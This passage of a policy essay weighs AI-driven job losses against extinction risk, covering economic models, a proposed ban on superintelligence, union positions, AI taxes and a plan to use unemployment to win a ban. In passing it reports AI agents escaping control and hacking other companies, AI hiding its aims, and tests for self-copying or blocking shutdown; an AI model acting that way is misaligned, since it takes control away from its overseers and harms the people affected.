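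The men in the study were aged 50 or under, had at least three years in their jobs and worked at larger firms. They may have lost more than a young worker with little experience would, but less than a translator whose whole occupation disappears, since even an ordinary recession doubled the men's losses.

The best use of a government's next dollar depends on how much loss it prevents, not on which loss is larger. Suppose the government can spend $1,000 a worker on retraining that prevents 5 per cent of the $33,600 loss, a benefit of $1,680. The same money spent on AI safety might cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, which is worth $1,000. Retraining would then be the better use of the money, even though extinction is the larger problem. If safety spending were twice as effective, its benefit would be $2,000 and it would be the better choice.

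### What if the inputs are guesses?

Nobody has measured the probability of extinction or the effect of safety spending on it. *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari, 2023) is a set of slides responding to Jones's 2025 paper, so its date must be wrong. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls Jones's attempt "admirably bold" and says that economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data. But he doubts the survey answers behind the risk figures. He lists overconfidence and question framing among the possible biases, and quotes critics who think the survey was slanted towards existential risk.

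Lashkari raises the possibility of a worst-case rule for such uncertainty, under which a government judges each policy by its worst expected result across all plausible probabilities. Suppose a measure costs $5,000 a person and halves the risk of extinction. If the risk is 0.02 per cent, the measure is worth $1,000 a person, which is less than it costs. If the risk is 5 per cent, it is worth $250,000. Under the worst-case rule the government pays for the measure, because doing nothing is far worse if the higher figure is right. People would then argue about which probabilities are plausible enough to include, since the highest one determines the policy.

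The cost of safety is also uncertain. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If they slow it down, new medicines and cheaper goods will arrive later, and Jones's spending figure doesn't include the loss from that delay.

### Trading the risk for growth

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Jones assumes that consumption per person grows by 2 per cent a year without AI and by 10 per cent with it. People should accept the gamble if their expected well-being is higher with AI, after allowing for the chance that everyone dies at the start.

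The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth, and half the yearly death rate |
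|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, people already live well enough that becoming much richer adds little, so they should accept little risk of death for it. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent. Longer life justifies a greater risk because it is the same kind of good as survival. If AI also cured enough diseases to raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200, a risk above 25 per cent would be worth taking in every row.

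These very large differences depend on a number that few voters have heard of, and one variant gives a more extreme result. When Jones discounts the future much less, and assumes that AI brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate, the largest acceptable risk of extinction rises above 90 per cent. The calculation is useful for finding out which assumptions matter, but because it can justify so high a risk of killing everyone, it would be reckless to take its answer as advice. Jones says the paper isn't meant to settle whether to shut AI down, and calls the yearly risks in one of its models "completely made up".

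### Very small probabilities of very large losses

If a life is worth $10 million, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, and a policy that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth $3.3 billion. If the government also counts a trillion future people at the same value, a policy that cuts the risk by only one in a billion is worth $10 billion. A job programme with well-measured benefits of $5 billion would rank below that policy, although nobody could detect a change of one in a billion. An opponent could claim, with just as much evidence, that the policy raises the risk by one in a billion, and the same calculation would then give a loss of $10 billion.

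Shulman and Thornley think democracies should not base policy on the value of all possible future lives, because a government that did so would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents had trained to rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would instead count what citizens will pay for their own safety, plus whatever those citizens are willing to give for the sake of future people. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges.

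This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a claimed one-in-a-million reduction in the risk is still worth billions to people alive now. A government could refuse to count any effect on the risk that is too small for evidence to support. It could still consider a measure that might halve a risk of 1 per cent.

### Is extinction the same as many deaths?

Economists work out the value of a life from small risks, often of about 1 in 10,000. They look, for example, at how much extra workers earn for dangerous jobs or how much people pay for smoke alarms. If people will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they value a life at $10 million. Jones's $100,000 comes from applying that figure to a risk 100 times as large. Many people who would pay the $1,000 don't have $100,000, and almost nobody has the $5 million that the same calculation gives for a 50 per cent risk.

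The figure could also be too low, because someone may take $1,000 for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death and still refuse any sum for certain death. Jones's full model partly accounts for this, since giving up consumption hurts more as people have less left, but its value of life still comes from small risks.

Treating extinction as the sum of individual deaths is a further assumption, and Lashkari asks whether the two are equally bad. Jones concedes that his method treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse. If 10 per cent of people died, the rest could still bring up children, whereas extinction would leave no one. If the chance of extinction is worse, the acceptable risks in the table above are too high.

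Some catastrophes would not kill anyone. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of the fulfilment people find in work. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, humanity would be comfortable but powerless. Nobody would die, so the value of a statistical life would put no price on the loss of power. An economist could ask what people would pay to keep their influence over government, but would have no equivalent of the wages paid for dangerous jobs from which to estimate the answer.

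### Who gains and who bears the risk

The average loss of $33,600 combines a loss of $168,000 for one worker in five with no loss for the other four. An average describes extinction much better because extinction would spare nobody. Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to losses that fall on poorer people. If γ is 2, as in Jones's 2025 model, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone who consumes half as much. The same correction would give more weight to layoffs among warehouse staff relative to layoffs among lawyers. The table of job losses instead gives more weight to layoffs among lawyers, because they have more pay to lose.

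People would also disagree about the gamble. Jones notes that poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they should be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for it. But that assumes they would share in the growth. If a worker's wages would grow by 2 per cent a year with or without AI, and the owners of AI companies would get everything else, she should accept no risk of extinction unless AI also lengthens her life. How a country divides the gains from AI therefore affects how much risk its people have reason to accept.

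The calculation also assumes that society can make a collective decision about AI, which *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* calls "a big if". In practice, companies make many of the decisions, and a company that goes ahead gets much of the profit but bears only a small share of the risk.

### Waiting when harm cannot be undone

A government can compensate a displaced worker or train her for another job, even if it does so badly, but it can't reverse extinction. Comparing the two harms as sums of money leaves out this difference, which affects when to act because delaying an irreversible step keeps the choice open.

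The value of delaying a powerful AI system depends on how much people learn or repair in the meantime. Suppose a system has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and a country can adopt it now or test it for a year first, which would cost $2,000 a person in lost benefits. If the tests would reveal half of the fatal flaws in time to avoid them, waiting cuts the risk by 0.05 percentage points, which is worth $5,000 a person, and the country should wait. If they would reveal only a tenth, waiting is worth $1,000 a person and the country should go ahead.

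Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled this choice for a whole economy. Each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back. In their numerical example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, with damage of one to five times their output.

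Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. By Bayes' rule, the 20 per cent chance of disaster falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40. The best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and add others as the estimated risk falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

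If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, even though the technology is better. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Another is that faster growth makes the distant future count for more, so losing a few years at the start matters relatively little. The result holds only when the possible damage is larger than the benefits. When the damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

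Acemoglu and Lensman give mass unemployment as one example of the damage, alongside disinformation and cyberattacks, so their model puts labour harms and other disasters on one scale. The model fits extinction less well because it measures damage in lost output, which they acknowledge may be wrong for existential risk. It also treats the disaster as equally likely to arrive in any year, whereas the danger from AI may grow with its abilities.

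They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. If some faults appear only in use, people learn less by waiting, and it may be better to try the technology in a few sectors first. Caution can also discourage invention. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after suppliers faced the threat of greater liability. A country that makes inventors wait might permanently lose some useful inventions.

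### Setting a limit first

Another approach is to set a maximum for catastrophic risk and compare economic effects only among the policies that stay below it. Similarly, engineers often compare bridge designs on price only after ruling out those that can't bear the load. The table compares four imaginary ways of introducing AI.

| Policy | Average gain per person | Risk of extinction | Gain minus the cost of the risk |
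|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | $60,000 | 0.5% | $10,000 |
| Moderate | $30,000 | 0.25% | $5,000 |
| Slow, with most gains going to owners | $12,000 | 0.08% | $4,000 |
| Slow, with gains shared with displaced workers | $10,000 | 0.08% | $2,000 |

On a single scale, the fast policy ranks first because its extra $30,000 over the moderate one outweighs an extra risk valued at $25,000. With a limit of 0.1 per cent on extinction risk, only the slow policies remain. Both carry the same risk, so a legislature can compare them without putting a price on human survival. It can debate whether an extra $2,000 on average is worth a less equal division.

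Acemoglu and Lensman analyse a rule of this type, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Firms in the less dangerous sectors may adopt the technology at any time, while those in the most dangerous sectors must wait until the risk of disaster is low enough. In their model, a well-chosen sandbox is better than no regulation as long as firms don't bear the full cost of the damage. A single tax on all AI use would slow adoption, but it couldn't make the most dangerous sectors adopt last if firms in those sectors would lose little in a disaster themselves.

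A limit on risk also has drawbacks. A limit of 0.1 per cent allows a risk of 0.099 per cent and forbids one of 0.101 per cent, however large the benefits of the second. If the forbidden policy would have cured cancer ten years sooner, people die because of the limit, and those deaths count as much as the ones it prevents. Someone also still has to estimate the risk to decide whether a policy exceeds the limit. Instead of a probability, regulators could use tests that produce results, such as whether a system can copy itself to other computers or prevent its operators from shutting it down, though these tests are imperfect.

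Someone also has to choose the limit. Jones's cutoffs of 4.9 and 1.9 per cent could serve as limits, but they depend on the same uncertain assumptions as his other calculations, and they weigh the danger against benefits that some people may never receive. A parliament could instead set a limit the way it sets a speed limit, by deciding how much danger some people may impose on others.

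## Where policies for workers and policies against catastrophe agree and conflict

Slowing AI down appeals both to people who fear for their jobs and to people who fear for humanity, but they may want to slow different things. A translator loses work when her agency adopts AI, which may be years after a company trained the model. The break-in at Hugging Face came out of a company's own tests and involved no customer. Limits on how employers use AI can therefore protect jobs without making AI safer. Restricting what AI companies train can improve safety, but it may not save the jobs that existing models threaten.

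| Measure | Effect on workers | Effect on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing frontier development | More time to adapt, though existing models can still replace people | Fewer dangerous new models, if competitors slow down too |
| Confining AI to defined uses | Keeps some jobs for people | Helps only if it limits what the system can do |
| Outside audits | Can catch unfair or intrusive systems, but not lawful layoffs | Can find dangerous abilities in time |
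| Liability | Compensates people for wrongful harm, but not for layoffs | Discourages smaller accidents |
| Taxes on AI use | Raise money for displaced workers | Little, unless they cover training |
| Augmentation | Makes workers more valuable | Keeps people able to take over from AI |
| Retraining and income support | Help directly | Almost none |

### Slowing development at the frontier

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would temporarily stop work on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced AI that exists at a given time. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers systems that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Companies could not train or modify such systems, or deploy any they hadn't yet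 released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations.

The sponsors' definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That might have covered products already on sale, given how well GPT-5.4 did on the GDPval test. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that by the time the bill was unveiled, the AI had to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also include any AI capable of disempowering humanity.

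The sponsors of the bill to ban artificial superintelligence argue for it because of the risk of catastrophe and make no argument about jobs. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) cites AI agents that escaped control and hacked other companies, and the danger that AI could help someone develop biological weapons. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

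Those odds improved somewhat when Democrats won both chambers in November. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the pause and the ban. But neither chamber's version has left committee, and both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January and would have to be reintroduced. President Trump could also veto the bill. He told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

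A slower pace could help workers a great deal. Suppose AI halves the number of jobs in an occupation of one million people, and 4 per cent of its workers retire or move on each year. If the change takes 17 years, employers can make the whole cut by not replacing people who leave. If it takes five years, about 815,000 workers will remain after these departures, and employers will have to dismiss 315,000 of them. Even the slower change would be hard on young people, because employers would hire almost none of them into the occupation for 17 years.

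But a pause on training would give workers less time than this suggests, because employers could go on finding uses for the models they already have. Offices could spend years reorganising around today's AI, as factories did around electricity. The bill would do more for workers later, by delaying AI that can do nearly everything, which is also the AI that people most fear losing control of.

Delaying AI could also lead to deaths. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, argued against the ban, saying that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. One person who replied to Ansari's post claimed to have terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider, because AI research might save his life. If a one-year pause delayed treatments that would save 50,000 American lives a year, 50,000 more Americans would die. The pause would still save more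 Americans than it killed, on average, if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.015 percentage points (50,000 divided by 330 million). Deaths from the delay would rise with every year the pause lasted, while the benefit would depend on what people did with the time.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies made a milder request. In the statement "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing such research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, explaining that competition keeps any one company or country from doing so alone.

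OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording. By one rough count, 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Soares, of MIRI, complained that the signatories were "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz would also have liked a stronger text, but thought the vagueness had won signatures, as it had for the economists' statement *We Must Act Now* two weeks earlier.

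The signatories don't mention employment, although they want to pace the automation of a job that many of them hold. A government with the tools to slow AI research for safety could also use them if unemployment rose too fast, provided that what the countries involved had agreed allowed it.

### What unions mean by "existential"

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, launched a set of AI principles for employers and lawmakers in the autumn of 2025. In the announcement, Lorena Gonzalez, the head of California's labour federation, said that "unregulated AI poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". The dangers the union leaders describe around this statement are production quotas set by algorithms, robots that threaten careers, and employers and technology companies that invade people's privacy, although the statement alone could be read as a warning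 about extinction.

A later announcement, the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*, is clearer. It uses "existential risks" to mean AI's risks to workers' jobs, safety, privacy, and civil and labour rights, and does not list loss of control. In these documents "existential" describes a threat to the way working people live, which is an ordinary use of the word but not how Bostrom or Yudkowsky use it. Gonzalez may well fear something larger, since she mentioned humanity, but neither announcement proposes anything to address it.

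"AI safety" is ambiguous in the same way. One of the unions' main examples is a California bill, vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom, to stop "robot bosses" from firing people without human oversight. A safety researcher at an AI company is more likely to be testing whether a model hides its aims. The AFL-CIO says that 80 per cent of Americans want strong government rules for AI safety and data security, but it's unclear from that figure which kind of safety they meant.

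### One shared letter and a dispute over data centres

In 2026, 40 organisations wrote to Congress asking it to put workers at the centre of federal AI law (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The signatories were worried about discrimination, privacy and the economic stability of working families, and didn't mention loss of control over AI. By 7 May the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, had added its name.

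The institute had already linked the two fears in the 2023 open letter it organised, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. The letter's signatories asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones" and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. Signing the workers' letter was easy for the institute because nothing in it would make a catastrophe more likely.

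Both camps also rely on state laws, which gives them a practical reason to cooperate. The organisations behind the workers' letter want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, called a federal attempt to stop states from enforcing AI rules a "power grab by Big Tech", according to *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025). A broad federal bar could block state laws on both robot bosses and frontier safety. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three frontier safety laws urged AI companies in September to slow down together. These lawmakers and the unions can defend the states' right to regulate without agreeing on what AI will do.

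Policies for workers and policies against catastrophe conflict over data centres. Sanders's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), combines fears of job loss and catastrophe more fully than his ban on superintelligence does. It quotes Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out". The bill would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws to review AI products before release, prevent job displacement and share the industry's wealth. Any data centre built after that would have to create union jobs.

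Union leaders rejected the moratorium anyway. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, said "No" when Semafor's Eleanor Mueller asked whether she would support one. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* explains that construction unions see data centres as a source of well-paid work. The president of the electricians' union has written of a "historic opportunity" to grow. A job on a building site now is worth more to an electrician than a promise of union jobs after the moratorium.

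A moratorium on new data centres would be an imprecise defence against catastrophe. It would limit computing power for hospitals and universities as much as for training new models, and companies could keep training models in the centres they already have. The conflict within the labour movement may be harder to settle than the one with safety campaigners, because most of the jobs construction unions gain end when a data centre is finished, while the AI running there may replace other unions' members for years.

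### Audits, liability and limits on use

Outside inspection is probably the easiest measure for both camps to support, since the same law can require tests for dangerous abilities and for unfair treatment of workers. A U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would bar anyone from deploying advanced AI unless they take part in a federal evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft, covers independent verification and whistleblowers.

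Whistleblower protections are both labour law and safety policy, because an engineer who sees AI agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't can lose her job for reporting it.

Suppose an accounting system passes every safety test. It keeps to its task, doesn't deceive its users and stops when told. If it also does the work of 90 out of 100 bookkeepers at a tenth of the price, a safety auditor will approve it and those bookkeepers will lose their jobs. Safety research can speed up job losses by making AI more reliable and obedient, and so more attractive to employers.

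An inspection just before release can also come too late, because the developer may already be using or testing the model. For this reason, the department that Sanders and Casar propose would monitor frontier systems at every stage.

Liability works best when someone suffers a specific wrong and can sue over it. The AFL-CIO objects to attempts in Congress to shield AI companies from liability, and anyone who wants those companies to be more careful has reason to object too. A company that had to pay for every server its agents broke into would watch those agents more closely. But buying a better machine is not a legal wrong, so a worker dismissed because of it usually has no claim. Nobody could sue after human extinction, but liability could still make extinction less likely by discouraging the smaller failures that might lead to it.

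Policies that confine AI to defined uses can restrict how a system may be used or limit its capabilities. The Teamsters have campaigned for the first kind, backing a California bill to require a human driver aboard self-driving trucks. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it twice. After its 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America won contract rules on how studios may use AI. Such rules protect jobs directly, but they do not reduce a model's ability to break into computers.

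Acemoglu's proposal for narrow-purpose models is of the second kind. His law-only model might be safer, but it could also be very good at a paralegal's job. To serve both aims, a government would need to limit the model's abilities and decide which parts of legal work to keep for people.

### Taxes on AI use

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies often charge by the token. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company would owe the government 10 cents on each dollar of AI use it sold. The tax would go to the country where people use the AI rather than the country where the company runs it, so countries without their own AI companies would get some of the money.

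Irwin and colleagues want to tax AI use partly because governments tend to tax labour more heavily than machines, which gives employers a reason to replace people. However, they would tax only final consumption. A household that bought $20 of AI use would generate $2 in tax, but an employer using AI as an input to its own products would generate none. The exemption is meant to protect investment, but it means the tax would not apply to many of the decisions that put people out of work.

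Extending the tax to employers wouldn't necessarily change those decisions either. If a clerk costs $50,000 a year and an AI doing the same work costs $5,000, a 10 per cent tax raises the cost of the AI to only $5,500. A token tax is therefore better suited to funding income support or retraining than to keeping people in their jobs.

A token tax would do little to prevent catastrophe. Companies don't sell tokens to themselves, so a tax at the point of sale wouldn't cover training new models or using AI internally to build its successor. Irwin and colleagues also discuss a tax on computing operations, which they consider a greater risk to innovation than a token tax. Someone who wants slower progress at the frontier might see that as an advantage if the tax covered training.

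The methods for collecting a token tax might be more useful for safety than the tax itself. Cloud companies, which rent computers to AI companies, would check how many tokens an AI company had really sold. If they couldn't verify the number, they would apply a rate based on average use, and if that failed too, auditors would inspect the system. Cloud companies already record whether a customer is training a model or running one. A government that could rely on those records could also use them to enforce a limit on training.

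AI taxes could make a government less willing to set such a limit, because a treasury that depended on them would lose money whenever the government slowed AI down. Even if the taxes paid for generous benefits at first, this dependence would be close to the kind described as a danger in the theory of gradual disempowerment.

### Helping workers without slowing AI

Encouraging companies to use AI to assist workers rather than replace them gives some protection against catastrophe, because it keeps people who know the work. A hospital whose doctors use AI as an adviser, for example, could still switch it off. But this approach doesn't make the most advanced models any safer, and doctors who rely on AI advice for long enough may lose the skill to work without it.

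Retraining helps people find other work or keep up with the tools in their present jobs. Mills Rodrigo reports that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are putting $23 million over five years into free AI training for teachers, together with the American Federation of Teachers. That is about $13 for each of the union's 1.8 million members. Even a much larger programme would not change the risk of losing control of AI, except by training a few of the people who might inspect AI systems.

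A guaranteed income can keep unemployed people out of poverty, but it doesn't protect them from an AI that nobody can shut down. Bernie Sanders has proposed 50 per cent public ownership of American AI companies and a $1,000 dividend for every American. As half-owner, the government could vote for more cautious development, but it would also have a financial interest in moving faster.

Shuler was sceptical when Mueller asked her about Trump's similar idea that AI companies should give the government shares. She agreed that she cares more about how companies create the returns than who receives them. A dividend gives union members money but no say at work, where their union can bargain over how the employer uses AI.

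### Using unemployment to win a ban

Income support might also make people less angry about AI, which is a drawback under one proposal. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred look for a way to win a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research. They think such a ban needs more public support than arguments about extinction are likely to create. Accidents might create that support, but companies can dismiss a small accident as a glitch, a large one could come too late, and an AI that hides its aims might give no warning.

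Mass job losses would be harder to explain away. Unions already have members, money and allies abroad, and small businesses threatened by AI might join them. Sterri and Skjelbred hope these groups would demand a freeze on AI to protect jobs, and that the freeze would protect humanity as a side effect.

The plan works only if job losses come quickly. When they come slowly, new jobs appear, governments make small concessions, and workers blame themselves for not having retrained. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who fear extinction might, for a time, support faster automation and oppose labour protections, taxes on AI and a basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. This proposal sets the two aims against each other more directly than any other, since it would use workers' losses to prevent catastrophe.

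They admit that this is "at the very least, ethically dubious", but defend it by arguing that society already lets firms replace workers with machines, because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run. That may excuse a firm that automates to make cheaper goods, but not a campaigner who blocks a laid-off worker's benefits so that she will be angry enough to march. The campaigner would be harming her on purpose, for the sake of a ban that might never come.

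The plan could also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Sterri and Skjelbred note that mass unemployment could increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI, help authoritarian parties into power, and raise tensions between countries that would need to cooperate on a ban. They reply that AI has spread slowly enough so far for some acceleration to be safe. But slow adoption is also a reason to doubt that the shock will arrive. In the American payroll data, young people's employment fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them. Sterri and Skjelbred expect workers to blame themselves for quiet losses of this kind.

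Dangerous AI might also arrive before mass unemployment does. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will stop paying for bigger models unless companies can sell the current ones, so widespread automation should come first. That is plausible as long as investors demand revenue, but they can also pay for years of research in the hope of a much larger return.

The need for secrecy is another difficulty. Some campaigners would have to speed up automation while others befriended the unions, and Sterri and Skjelbred concede that the plan could defeat itself if it became public. Unions would be unlikely to forgive allies who had lobbied against unemployment benefits. American unions also have not been asking for a ban on AI research. At its June 2026 convention, the AFL-CIO passed a resolution in favour of "responsible and careful technological change".

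If unions won a ban, they might want it to cover safety research too, since a more reliable AI is also a better substitute for a worker. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that unions would distinguish safety research from other AI research, so that safety work could continue until it was possible to lift the ban. But lifting the ban would let employers start replacing people again, so unions would have a strong reason to keep it.
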